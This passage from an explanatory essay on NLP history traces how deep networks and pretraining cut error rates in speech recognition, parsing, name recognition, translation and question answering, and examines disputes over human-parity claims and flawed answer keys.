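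Recurrent networks improved both the acoustic model and the language model, which works only with text. Older language models counted short sequences of words, whereas an LSTM can use everything said so far. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, measured the difference in Microsoft's recogniser. The full system's error rate on Switchboard was 7.3% with a count-based language model and 5.8% with LSTM language models, a reduction of about a fifth without any change to the acoustic models.

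### The dispute over the human error rate

Researchers had long cited a human error rate of 4% on conversational speech. Xiong and colleagues traced this figure to a "personal communication" with no clear source, so they measured human error themselves. They added the test calls, without comment, to one of the batches of recordings that a contractor transcribed for Microsoft every week. One transcriber typed each call and another corrected it. The transcribers' error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for Microsoft's system. Microsoft announced in October 2016 that it had reached human parity.

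IBM disagreed with the human figures. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) had three experienced transcribers listen to the audio several times and a fourth check their work. The best of the three had error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's recogniser came close on Switchboard, at 5.5%, but was far behind on CallHome, at 10.3%.

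The Switchboard test favours machines more than CallHome does, because 36 of its 40 speakers also appear in the training data and nearly all the training calls are between strangers, like those in the test. CallHome is a better test of how a recogniser copes with a different kind of conversation.

In August 2017 Microsoft matched IBM's human error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) concluded that human performance varies with the transcribers' effort. Counting from 2011, machines took five years to match Microsoft's ordinary professional transcribers on Switchboard and six to match IBM's careful ones. They took ten years on CallHome, where *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021) reports an error rate of 6.8%, the same as that of IBM's best transcriber.

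The speed surprised even the people building the systems. In May 2015 IBM's researchers extrapolated from past trends and predicted human accuracy "within the next decade". They had in mind the old estimate of 4% for human error, which the 2021 record still narrowly missed. By the newer measurements of human error, their forecast was much too cautious.

### The answer key and speech recognition today

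By 2021 a large share of the remaining Switchboard errors came from the reference transcripts used for scoring. Faria, Janin and colleagues hired a linguist to check these transcripts against the audio for *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022). The linguist could consult four human transcripts but no machine output, which avoided a bias towards the recognisers. Most of the changes concerned contractions. A script had expanded every "I'm" in the reference transcripts to "I am", so getting that one word wrong could count as two errors.

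The corrected transcripts alone lowered the error rate of IBM's record system from 4.4% to 2.7%, and further changes to the scoring lowered it to 2.3%. Under the new rules, the best of four commercial human transcription services had an error rate of 4.3%. IBM's system had the advantage of receiving recordings already cut into utterances, but the same help lowered the commercial recognisers' error rates by at most 1.3 percentage points, less than IBM's lead. People also tend to leave out stutters and filler words, which raises their error rate without making a transcript less useful. But IBM's system was still slightly ahead on a measure that ignores omissions.

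The gains carried over to other telephone calls. On the Fisher calls from the 2011 experiment, the error fell 68%, from 18.5% to the 5.9% reported by Tüske and colleagues, compared with a 73% fall on Switchboard. On the hardest of their other test sets, the error was still 9.0%.

Researchers have since moved on to broader tests. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems on 12 datasets, including long recordings and several European languages. According to *Position* (2026), a paper about the evidence behind benchmark records, the leaderboard is partly a response to the saturation of tests with short English recordings. Leading designs now often map sound to text with a single network, so they retain little of the recogniser in which researchers first used a deep network.

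### Tagging, parsing and finding names

Sentence analysis starts from written words. Part-of-speech tagging labels each word with a category such as noun, verb or preposition. The label depends on context: "man" is usually a noun, but in "the old man the boats" it is a verb. Parsing works out which words belong together and how. In "she saw the man with the telescope", this means determining whether "with the telescope" describes the man or the seeing. Name recognition finds names and sorts them by type, for example by classifying "Washington" as a person, a place or a football team.

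Taggers have a simple accuracy score because every word gets one label. Parsers and name recognisers can also mark too much or too little, so researchers combine two measures. Precision is the share of the system's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the right answers that the system found. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a text contains ten names and a system marks eight, six of them correctly, its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 score is 67%. A name counts as correct only if both its boundaries and its type are right, and the same rule applies to each phrase in parsing. The error figures below are 100% minus the F1 score, although this is not strictly a share of test items.

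The standard English test for tagging and parsing is the Penn Treebank's *Wall Street Journal* section, about a million words of news with grammatical labels added by hand. For names it is CoNLL-2003, a set of Reuters news stories from a shared contest. The table shows leading results from different periods:

| Task | Year | Method | Score | Error | Relative reduction since the previous result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
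| Tagging | 2003 | Hand-designed features | 97.2% | 2.8% | – |
| Tagging | 2018 | Recurrent network | 98.0% | 2.0% | 26% |
| Parsing | 2006 | Hand-designed features | 92.1% | 7.9% | – |
| Parsing | 2016 | Recurrent network | 93.8% | 6.2% | 22% |
| Parsing | 2020 | Pretrained network | 96.4% | 3.6% | 42% |
| Names | 2005 | Hand-designed features | 89.3% | 10.7% | – |
| Names | 2009 | Hand-designed features and word clusters | 90.9% | 9.1% | 15% |
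| Names | 2016 | Recurrent network | 91.2% | 8.8% | 3% |
| Names | 2021 | Pretrained networks | 94.6% | 5.4% | 39% |

In part-of-speech tagging, *Morphosyntactic Tagging with a Meta-BiLSTM Model over Context Sensitive Token Encodings* (Bohnet, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) reached 98.0% accuracy with a recurrent network. The error rate had taken fifteen years, from 2003, to fall by 26%, about the reduction Manning had in mind for a single sudden advance.

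Parsing improved almost as slowly. *Effective Self-Training for Parsing* (McClosky, Charniak and Johnson, 2006) reached 92.1% by training a parser on extra text it had labelled itself. Ten years later, *Parsing as Language Modeling* (Choe and Charniak, 2016) reached 93.8% with an LSTM. Over the same period, the error rate on Switchboard fell by well over half.

Scores for recognizing names in text hardly improved when neural networks arrived. *Phrase Clustering for Discriminative Learning* (Lin and Wu, 2009) reported 90.9% without a neural network, and *End-to-end Sequence Labeling via Bi-directional LSTM-CNNs-CRF* (Ma and Hovy, 2016) reported 91.2% with one.

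The larger reductions in error came after 2016, mostly from networks pretrained on huge amounts of text. *Rethinking Self-Attention* (Mrini, Dernoncourt and colleagues, 2020) used one such network to reach 96.4% in parsing. *Automated Concatenation of Embeddings for Structured Prediction* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) combined several to reach 94.6% in recognizing names.

### Why Manning credited word vectors

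Older language programs treated each word as a separate symbol and had to learn about it from examples of that word alone, an approach Manning called "conceptually bankrupt". Longer sequences were even harder to learn, because a vocabulary of 30,000 words allows 27 trillion three-word sequences, and even a very large collection of text contains only a tiny fraction of them.

A word vector replaces the symbol with a list of perhaps 50 to 300 numbers. The training program starts with random numbers and goes through ordinary text. At each position it uses the vectors to predict a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word, then adjusts the vectors to improve the prediction. Words that appear in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. Nobody has to label the text, so the program can learn from hundreds of millions of words, while a labelled training set may contain only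 a few hundred thousand.

In *Natural Language Processing (Almost) from Scratch*, Collobert, Weston and colleagues (2011) trained a fairly shallow network to recognise names. Its F1 score was 81.5% when it learned word vectors only from the labelled examples. The same network design scored 88.7% when it started with vectors from unlabelled text, a 39% reduction in error. In the speech experiment of the same year, by contrast, adding layers brought the largest single gain.

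The 39% reduction started from a score of 81.5%, well below the 89.3% of the best older system that Collobert and colleagues used for comparison. With the help of a list of known names, their network scored slightly higher than that system, at 89.6%. Older systems had other ways of getting much of the same information. Their designers supplied features such as capital letters and word endings, and Lin and Wu grouped similar phrases automatically using text from the web. Word vectors were valuable because they made much of the manual work unnecessary, but they did not lower the best error rate by much.

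Many papers of the time added vectors to an otherwise conventional system and gained a couple of percentage points. Manning wanted researchers to go further and build networks that could work out the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts.

### How much of the slow progress was label noise

Tagging had little room for improvement. In *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* (2011), Manning examined 100 errors by a leading tagger. The answer key was wrong in 15.5% of them and inconsistent or without a clear standard in another 28%. In 12%, the right label was unclear. More than half of the errors were therefore ones that a better tagger could not reliably fix.

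If that sample is typical, about 1.5 of the 2.8 percentage points of error in 2003 could not be removed. The fall to 2.0% by 2018 then eliminated more than half of the removable error, compared with the 26% of all error shown in the table. The estimate is rough because 100 errors are a small sample and a network can learn some of the annotators' inconsistent habits. Even so, tagging is a poor test of whether neural networks suit language, because no method could have halved the measured error in one year without reproducing many of the faults in the answer key.

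The name labels in CoNLL-2003 have similar problems. Rücker and Akbik (2023), in *CleanCoNLL*, corrected 7% of the labels. Before the correction, 47% of the apparent errors in their analysis were correct answers marked wrong because of faulty labels. Afterwards the share was 6%, and the best F1 score rose to 97.1%. Liu and Ritter (2023), in *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, tested more than 20 name recognisers on recent news and found that pretrained ones such as RoBERTa lost no accuracy, although their training examples were decades old.

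Label noise cannot explain the slow progress in parsing, however. The error fell from 7.9% in 2006 to 3.6% in 2020 on the same test with the same answer key, so more than half of the 2006 error was removable. Label noise also cannot fully explain the pause in name recognition between 2009 and 2016, because the error later fell by another 39% against the original labels.

### What the comparison means for Manning's suggestion

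Manning's idea that dramatic gains might be limited to signal processing fits the early speech results well, because the deep network replaced the component that turned sound into categories. Parsers have no such component, and their error rate did not fall suddenly even though there was plenty of room for improvement.

Results from the recogniser's language model suggest that the type of input did not determine how much a neural network could help. The language model never processes sound, yet replacing models based on word counts with recurrent networks removed about a fifth of Microsoft's remaining errors. This was a larger reduction than deep acoustic models achieved on YouTube videos and broadcast news.

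Parsing is the best evidence for Manning's view as of 2015, but its later progress is also the best evidence against a permanent limit. Its error fell by 42% between 2016 and 2020, although the input and the correct answers stayed the same. The main change was that the networks learned more from other text before they saw any labelled sentences.

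## Machine translation after the switch to neural networks

A translation system takes in words and puts out words, so translation is not a signal processing task in Manning's sense. But he saw in translation the first signs that deep networks could work for language, and evidence that he was right came within months of his article. Because a sentence usually has many correct translations, outputs can't be marked right or wrong against an answer key, and estimates of the gain depend on human judgement.

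### Phrase-based translation

Until about 2015, the leading systems were phrase-based. They learned from parallel text (documents that exist in two languages, such as parliamentary records). A program first worked out which words corresponded in each pair of sentences. It then collected short matching sequences of words in a phrase table and counted how often each translation occurred. If "im Haus" appeared 100 times and matched "in the house" 60 times, that translation had a probability of 0.6.

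To translate a new sentence, the program cut it into phrases, looked up candidate translations and searched for the combination and order with the best total:

score = a × log(phrase probabilities) + b × log(language model probability) − c × (distance that phrases move)

The language model favoured fluent output, and engineers tuned the weights a, b and c on sample translations.

Such a system handles local patterns well but distant ones badly. In the German sentence "Sie hat das Buch, das ich ihr geliehen habe, gelesen" ("She has read the book that I lent her"), seven words separate "hat" from "gelesen", which together mean "has read". No phrase in the table is likely to cover both, so the program has to translate them separately and move one a long way, which the last term of the formula penalizes.

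### Encoder, decoder and attention

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, replaced all these parts with two recurrent networks. The first, the encoder, reads the source sentence word by word, and its final state is a list of numbers that represents the whole sentence. The second, the decoder, starts from that list and produces the translation one word at a time. At each step it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the source and on the words it has already produced:

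p(translation | source) = p(word 1 | source) × p(word 2 | source, word 1) × …

Training adjusts the weights of both networks together to make the human translations in the parallel text more probable. The system has no phrase table and no separate rule for word order.

The weak point was the list of numbers between the two networks, which had the same length for a sentence of five words as for one of fifty. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) removed this bottleneck in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Their encoder keeps one list, h, for every source word. Before each output word, a small network gives every source position a relevance score, s, and the decoder receives a weighted average:

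weight of position i = exp(sᵢ) / sum of exp(s) over all positions

context = sum of (weight of position i × hᵢ)

If three source words have scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are 79%, 11% and 11%, so the decoder works mainly from the first word. This mechanism, called attention, lets the decoder split most of its weight between the German words "hat" and "gelesen" when it produces "read", however far apart they are.

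*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which keeps attention and drops the recurrent networks. The transformer uses learned weights to turn each word's list of numbers into three new lists, called a query, a key and a value. To score how relevant word B is to word A, it multiplies A's query by B's key entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by the square root of the lists' length. The same formula as before turns these scores into weights, and A's new representation is the weighted average of the values. The transformer computes several sets of queries, keys and values in parallel, so one set can link verbs to their subjects while another links pronouns to names. These calculations ignore word order, so the network adds a code for each position to the input.

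A transformer can process all the words of a training sentence at once, whereas a recurrent network has to process them one at a time. This makes transformers well suited to graphics processors. The largest transformer in "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors and beat the best earlier English–German result by more than two BLEU points.

### Why BLEU is not an error rate

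BLEU, which IBM researchers published in 2002, compares a system's output with a human reference translation. It counts what share of the output's single words also occur in the reference, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by a penalty if the output is shorter than the reference:

BLEU = penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

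Suppose the reference translation is "the committee rejected the plan on Tuesday evening". The table shows scores for two outputs of the same length, so there is no length penalty.

| Output | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the committee rejected the proposal on Tuesday evening | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 1/5 | 50 |
| the committee approved the plan on Tuesday evening | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 59 |

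The first output is a good translation. The second states the opposite decision but scores higher, because its one wrong word is closer to the edge of the sentence and so breaks fewer word sequences.

Researchers calculate BLEU over thousands of sentences, where accidents of wording partly cancel out, and it was useful for comparing versions of one system. But subtracting it from 100 does not give an error rate. A perfect translator who chooses different words from the reference translation will score far below 100, and nobody knows in advance how far. Because the score that corresponds to zero error is unknown, a relative reduction in error calculated from BLEU has no meaning.

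Post-editing gives a better measure. A professional corrects the machine's output, and a program counts the words inserted, deleted, replaced or moved per 100 words, much as it would count a speech recogniser's mistakes. This count only roughly reflects the work involved. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) had more than 30 professional English–Czech translators edit neural output. Better systems needed fewer changes, but the relationship between system quality and time saved was less simple, and BLEU did not reliably predict either the editing time or the quality of the final text.

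### The gains of 2015 and 2016

*Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation Quality* (Bentivogli, Bisazza and colleagues, 2016) is the clearest comparison of the two methods. It used English–German translations of TED talks from a contest held in late 2015. Professional translators corrected the output of one neural and three phrase-based systems on the same 600 sentences. The neural output needed 26% less correction than that of the best phrase-based system. Errors in word choice fell by 17%, errors in word endings by 19%, and errors in word order by half. Errors in verb placement, a long-standing weakness, fell by 70%.

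BLEU rose from about 25 to 31 on these sentences. Treating 100 minus BLEU as an error rate would give a fall from 75% to 69%, a relative reduction of only 8%.

The neural system came from Manning's own group at Stanford, and the contest took place in the month his article appeared. So the first 25% reduction in a "higher-level" language task came just as he wrote that none had been seen. The reduction only just passes the threshold, though, and concerns one language pair and one kind of text.

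Google's figures cover more languages. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) reported that the new system made 60% fewer translation errors on average than the phrase-based system then in use. People fluent in both languages compared translations of 500 sentences per language direction, taken from Wikipedia and news sites, and scored each from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The 60% is the share of the gap between the old system and human translators that the new system closed, rather than a count of errors. The last column of the table uses the gap to a perfect score of 6 instead, which is closer to what the other cases call an error reduction.

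| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Gap to human closed | Gap to perfect closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% | 49% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% | 34% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% | 28% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% | 28% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% | 31% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% | 25% |

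By this stricter measure, the reduction is between a quarter and a half. A six-point scale is crude, and raters may not treat the step from 5 to 6 like the step from 3 to 4. The sentences were also fairly simple, and the raters saw them without context. Still, within about a year of Manning's article, two groups using different methods, languages and texts both found gains at or above his lower figure. These gains amount to the sudden reduction he had not yet seen, and they are evidence against his suggestion that such gains might be possible only in signal processing.

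### The human-parity claim of 2018

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that it had matched human translators in translating news from Chinese to English. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue et al., 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for human and machine translations. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time and rated the translation from 0 to 100. Microsoft's best combination of transformer-based systems and a new professional translation each averaged about 69.

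Two groups reanalysed the same translations that year, and both disagreed. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk changed the raters and the amount of text. They asked professional translators to choose between the human and machine versions, first of single sentences and then of whole articles. The translators separately judged adequacy (whether the English conveys the Chinese meaning) and fluency (whether it is good English).

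| Text shown | Criterion | Preferred human | Preferred machine | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | Adequacy | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| Whole articles | Adequacy | 52% | 37% | 11% |
| Single sentences | Fluency | 51% | 32% | 17% |
| Whole articles | Fluency | 50% | 22% | 29% |

When the professionals rated single sentences for adequacy, the machine's small lead was not statistically significant, which agrees with Microsoft's result. They clearly preferred the human version when they rated whole articles. A system that translates each sentence separately may give the same company or phone app a different name each time, and a rater who sees only one sentence cannot notice this.

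Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found another problem with the test. Half of the Chinese sentences were translations of English news. Translated text tends to be simpler and to keep traces of the original language, which makes it easier to translate back into English. Raters ranked the human translation significantly above Microsoft's for sentences first written in Chinese, but there was no significant difference for those first written in English. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between human and machine translation than other bilingual raters did, and agreed with one another more often.

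Microsoft's result was therefore accurate under its own definition, but the definition was easy to meet. Raters may find no difference because none exists, or because they and the test were not sensitive enough to detect it. As with speech recognition, the date when machines matched humans depends on which humans they were compared with, and in translation it also depends on who judged the output.

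### Large language models against human translators

WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, has since adopted most of the critics' advice. Its organisers collect new texts every year, so no system can have been tuned to the test items, and the results also show whether the gains hold on fresh data. The texts are all originally written in the source language, and the raters see them in context. In most language pairs, raters mark each error as minor or major and then score the passage from 0 to 100. The organisers group systems into clusters based on a statistical test of which ones they can tell apart.

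*Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2024) reports that human translations were in the top cluster for 7 of 11 language pairs. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports the same for 6 of 15. The two results are not directly comparable, because the languages differed and the organisers deliberately chose harder texts in 2025. Almost all entrants in 2025 used large language models. People rated 16 pairs that year, including one without a human translation, and the general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best or joint-best machine in 14 of them.

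| Language pair (2025) | Human | Best machine |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |

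Human translators alone ranked first in the first four pairs and in Japanese to Chinese, which the organisers scored on a different scale. In English to Korean they shared first place with two machines. The widest gap between humans and machines was in Icelandic, which has few speakers and little text to learn from. But a shortage of text can't explain the gap in Japanese, and in Egyptian Arabic part of the problem was that many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the dialect.

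The choice of raters may again matter. For six pairs, the raters were professional translators or, in some cases, linguists experienced in judging translations, and the human version came first or joint first in five. For the other nine, the raters were paid crowd workers or a university group that included students, and the human version came first in only one. We would expect this pattern from Toral and colleagues' result, but the languages differ too, so it doesn't by itself prove that the choice of raters made the difference.

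The human translations also varied in quality, since a different sponsor paid for each language and several agencies did the work. Both human raters and automatic judges gave the Russian translation low scores. For Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9.8 and the human translation 9.6, both too low for the similar scores to count as parity. Many systems had produced Swahili instead of Maasai.

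Automatic scores would have given a very different ranking. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system whose developers had used automatic judges as a training signal, came first by the automatic measures in every language pair but one. Its first places included Egyptian Arabic, where human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ratings that WMT released for 2026. Human translation from scratch had the highest average rating of all entries. Machine output that a person had corrected came second or eighth, depending on whether the average counted documents or passages equally. But human translations were available for only six of the sixteen language pairs analysed, and raters scored different entries on different texts, so the overall ranking does not show that human translation was best in any particular language.

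Comparisons on identical passages are safer. The team's own entry, which used the most promising of several models' translations, scored 5.7 points below human translation from scratch and, on a different set of texts and languages, 5.9 points below the average of the six strongest machine systems. Together, these results suggest that the best machines were close to the human level. Speech made up only a fifth of the passages in the comparison with human translation but accounted for about half of the entry's deficit, which was 14 points on speech and under 4 elsewhere. Raters judged the speech translations against the video, while the team's models worked from an automatic transcript and at most a short description of the scene.

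The way raters score translations now affects the ranking as much as the systems do. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports new ratings for a sample of the 2024 texts. The original overall scores had put seven of eight entries in one cluster. In the more detailed ratings, machines surpassed the human translation on accuracy, but the ranking depended on which quality was rated.

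## Language-understanding tests after pretraining

A translation system can learn from tens of millions of sentences that people have already translated for other purposes, but most language tasks have no such supply of examples. RTE, a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, has about 2,500 labelled training examples, and making more means paying people to write and label them. In 2018 several research groups showed that a network needs far fewer labelled examples if it first learns from ordinary text. This brought the sudden drops in error that Manning had not yet seen in 2015, and systems soon passed the human scores on the main tests of language understanding.

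### Predicting words

The first step is pretraining. As with word vectors, training uses ordinary, unlabelled text, and the network learns to predict words from the words around them.

The language researcher Sebastian Ruder gives an example in The Gradient's *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived*, published in 2018. The network receives "The service was poor, but the food was" and has to predict the next word. It gives every word in its vocabulary a score, and the formula used for attention weights turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the next word in the text is "delicious" and the network gave it a probability of 2%. The training program calculates a loss:

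loss = −ln(probability of the actual word) = −ln(0.02) = 3.9

It then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss and moves on to the next word. If the network later gives "delicious" 20% in the same place, the loss is 1.6.

A good guess here requires knowing that the word should be an adjective, suit food, and be favourable, because "but" signals a contrast with "poor". The network learns these rules without anyone programming them, to the extent that they lower the loss over millions of sentences.

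A network that predicts the next word can only use the words before it. To train a network that uses the words on both sides, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, hid words within the text and had the network restore them. In "my dog is hairy", for example, the program might blank out "hairy". BERT is a transformer, the design first used for translation, and its larger version has 340 million weights. The program selected 15% of the words for prediction. It blanked out 80% of these, but replaced 10% with random words and left 10% unchanged because the network's later tasks would contain no blanks. BERT also learned to tell whether one passage followed another. The training text was English Wikipedia and a collection of books, totalling 3.3 billion words, and training the larger version took four days on 64 specialised chips.

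### Adapting the network to a task

In the second step, fine-tuning, researchers add a small output layer to the pretrained network and continue training on labelled examples. For a task with three possible answers, the new layer turns the network's summary of the text into three scores. For finding an answer within a passage, BERT needs only two new lists of numbers, one for the start of the answer and one for the end. If Tᵢ is the network's representation of word i and S is the start list, then

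p(answer starts at word i) = exp(S·Tᵢ) / sum of exp(S·Tⱼ) over all words

where S·Tᵢ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Training adjusts S and the end list together with all the old weights. It takes at most an hour on a single cloud processor, since the network already represents most of what it needs.

Devlin and colleagues trained two smaller versions of BERT on the same text, both without the passage-order exercise. The version that read in both directions scored 87.9% on a question-answering test, compared with 77.8% for the version that read only from left to right. Reading in both directions thus reduced error by 45%.

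Other groups had already tried variants of the method that year. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) describes ELMo, which kept the pretrained weights fixed. ELMo consisted of recurrent networks that processed text forwards and backwards. A separate network for each task received a weighted sum of their layers as extra input. A word's vector therefore depended on the sentence it appeared in, unlike the fixed word vectors that Manning had credited with most of the earlier gains.

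Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, adapted a whole pretrained network to classify text. Their method, ULMFiT, first trains a recurrent network to predict words in 103 million words of Wikipedia, then in text from the target task, such as film reviews, and finally trains it on the task's labels. Careless training on the labels can erase what the network learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Howard and Ruder therefore trained only the last layer at first, then added the others one at a time, and changed the lower layers more slowly than the upper ones. On film reviews, these and related precautions lowered the validation error from 6.9% to 5.0%.

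Pretraining helped most where labels were scarce. It lowered ULMFiT's validation error from 10.7% to 5.7% on a set of 5,500 labelled questions, but only from 5.5% to 5.4% on 120,000 news articles. With 100 labelled film reviews, ULMFiT did as well as a network trained from scratch on 1,000. When it was also trained on 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched a network trained from scratch on 10,000 labelled ones.

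### Ruder's comparison with ImageNet

For years, vision researchers had taken networks trained to classify ImageNet pictures, replaced the last layer and fine-tuned them for other tasks, such as finding objects or estimating a person's pose. The lower layers already detected edges and the upper layers detected parts of objects, so a new task could need very few examples. Ruder argued that language research had now reached the same point. Word vectors had supplied only the first layer of a network, which he compared to starting a vision network with only edge detectors, while a pretrained language model supplied all the layers.

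He then asked which language task could serve the purpose ImageNet had served in computer vision. It had to offer millions of examples and represent the problems of the whole field. Translation, parsing and question answering all had large datasets, but he chose word prediction because it draws on grammar, meaning and some knowledge of the world, and because its training data is almost unlimited. He expected that within a year practitioners would download pretrained language models instead of word vectors.

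Ruder's argument for an "ImageNet moment" in language concerns the reuse of learned features. He mentions AlexNet's victory in 2012, but he does not claim that error rates in language would fall along the same curve as those in vision. Vision researchers first reduced the error on ImageNet with networks trained on labels for that task and reused the networks afterwards, whereas many of the largest falls in language error came from reuse.

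### The error reductions of 2018

ULMFiT's abstract reports error reductions of 18% to 24% "on the majority of datasets". In the detailed results, the reductions on all six datasets were below Manning's 25%, and three were in the abstract's range: 24% for sorting news by topic, 22% for film reviews and 18% for judging whether a business review is positive. The other three were between 2% and 8%, and the largest of these was not statistically significant.

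ULMFiT lowered the error on film reviews from 5.9% to 4.6%, a reduction of about 22%. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 2.9% of the labels in this test set are wrong. If 2.9% is the lowest error a model can reach, ULMFiT removed about 43% of the error that could be removed.

For ELMo, the size of the gain depends heavily on the comparison. Peters and colleagues report reductions of about 6% to 25% relative to their own systems without ELMo. These were good systems but not always the best available. Against the best earlier single system, which is the comparison used for images and speech, the reductions are smaller:

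| Task | Reduction against own system | Reduction against best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | 25% | 9% |
| Judging whether a sentence follows | 6% | 1% |
| Finding who did what to whom | 17% | 16% |
| Linking mentions of the same thing | 10% | 10% |
| Recognising names | 21% | 4% |
| Rating film reviews on five levels | 7% | 2% |

Ruder described improvements of 10% to 20% over the state of the art "in many cases such as with ELMo", but by the stricter comparison, only one of the six improvements clearly exceeds 10%.

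BERT's gains were larger. The next table compares its error with that of the best earlier system that Devlin and colleagues list. Error is 100% minus the F1 score for SQuAD and the share of wrong answers for the other tests.

| Test | Best earlier error | BERT's error | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI (does this sentence contain the answer?) | 12.6% | 7.3% | 42% |
| SWAG (choose the likeliest continuation) | 22.0% | 13.7% | 38% |
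| MNLI (does this sentence follow?) | 17.9% | 13.3% | 26% |
| SST-2 (is this film review positive?) | 6.8% | 5.1% | 25% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions, some without an answer) | 22.0% | 16.9% | 23% |
| RTE (like MNLI, with few training examples) | 38.3% | 29.9% | 22% |
| SQuAD 1.1 (questions about a passage) | 8.3% | 6.8% | 18% |

Four of the seven reductions are at least as large as Manning's lower figure. On QNLI, SWAG and MNLI, the previous best system was GPT, another pretrained transformer, which OpenAI had published earlier the same year. Compared with the best systems before GPT, BERT reduced the error by 31% on MNLI and 59% on QNLI. These sudden reductions came about three years after Manning's article, in tasks that involve no signal processing. But in recognising names, BERT scored 92.8%, slightly below the existing record of 93.1%.

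### Questions about a passage

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) covers the years before and after pretrained transformers. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowd workers to write 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. The F1 score measures how much the words in a system's answer overlap with those in the official one, ignoring "a", "an" and "the". If the official answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and a system selects only "monsoon trough", its precision is 100%, its recall is 50% and its F1 score is 67%. An error rate based on F1 therefore includes partial credit, unlike the error rate on ImageNet.

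The first system, built by the dataset's creators with hand-designed features, had an error of 49%. Within about four months, another group's neural network had reduced it to 30%, a relative fall of 39%. This is well above Manning's threshold, and it came two years before BERT. But the older method was a first attempt on a new test, whereas researchers had spent years refining the systems that AlexNet beat.

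According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the best system passed the human score of 91.2% in September 2018, shortly before BERT appeared. Over the previous 25 months the error had fallen from 32% to below 9%, an average drop of 46% a year, compared with a third a year in the ImageNet contest. By 2020 the error was 4.6%.

The human score on SQuAD is unreliable. Several people had answered each test question, and Rajpurkar and colleagues scored the second answer as the human attempt, using the others as the correct answers. In the original paper this gave 86.8% on the test questions and 90.5% on a separate development set. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival dataset, measured human performance on SQuAD by another method and got 80.7%. Many of the mismatches were only about how much of a phrase to include. If 86.8% had remained the standard, machines would have reached the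 human level by November 2017, when a combination of ELMo systems scored 87.4%.

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) made the test harder by adding 53,775 questions that the accompanying paragraphs do not answer. One paragraph mentions an unnamed treaty of 1937 and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. When asked for the name of the treaty, a careless reader may give the name of the act. The best system tested scored 85.8% on the old version of the test and 66.3% on the new one. People scored 89.5% on the new version, this time by a majority vote over an average of 4.8 answers per question. Machines reached that level by March 2019, about ten months after the first results.

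### Tests with many tasks

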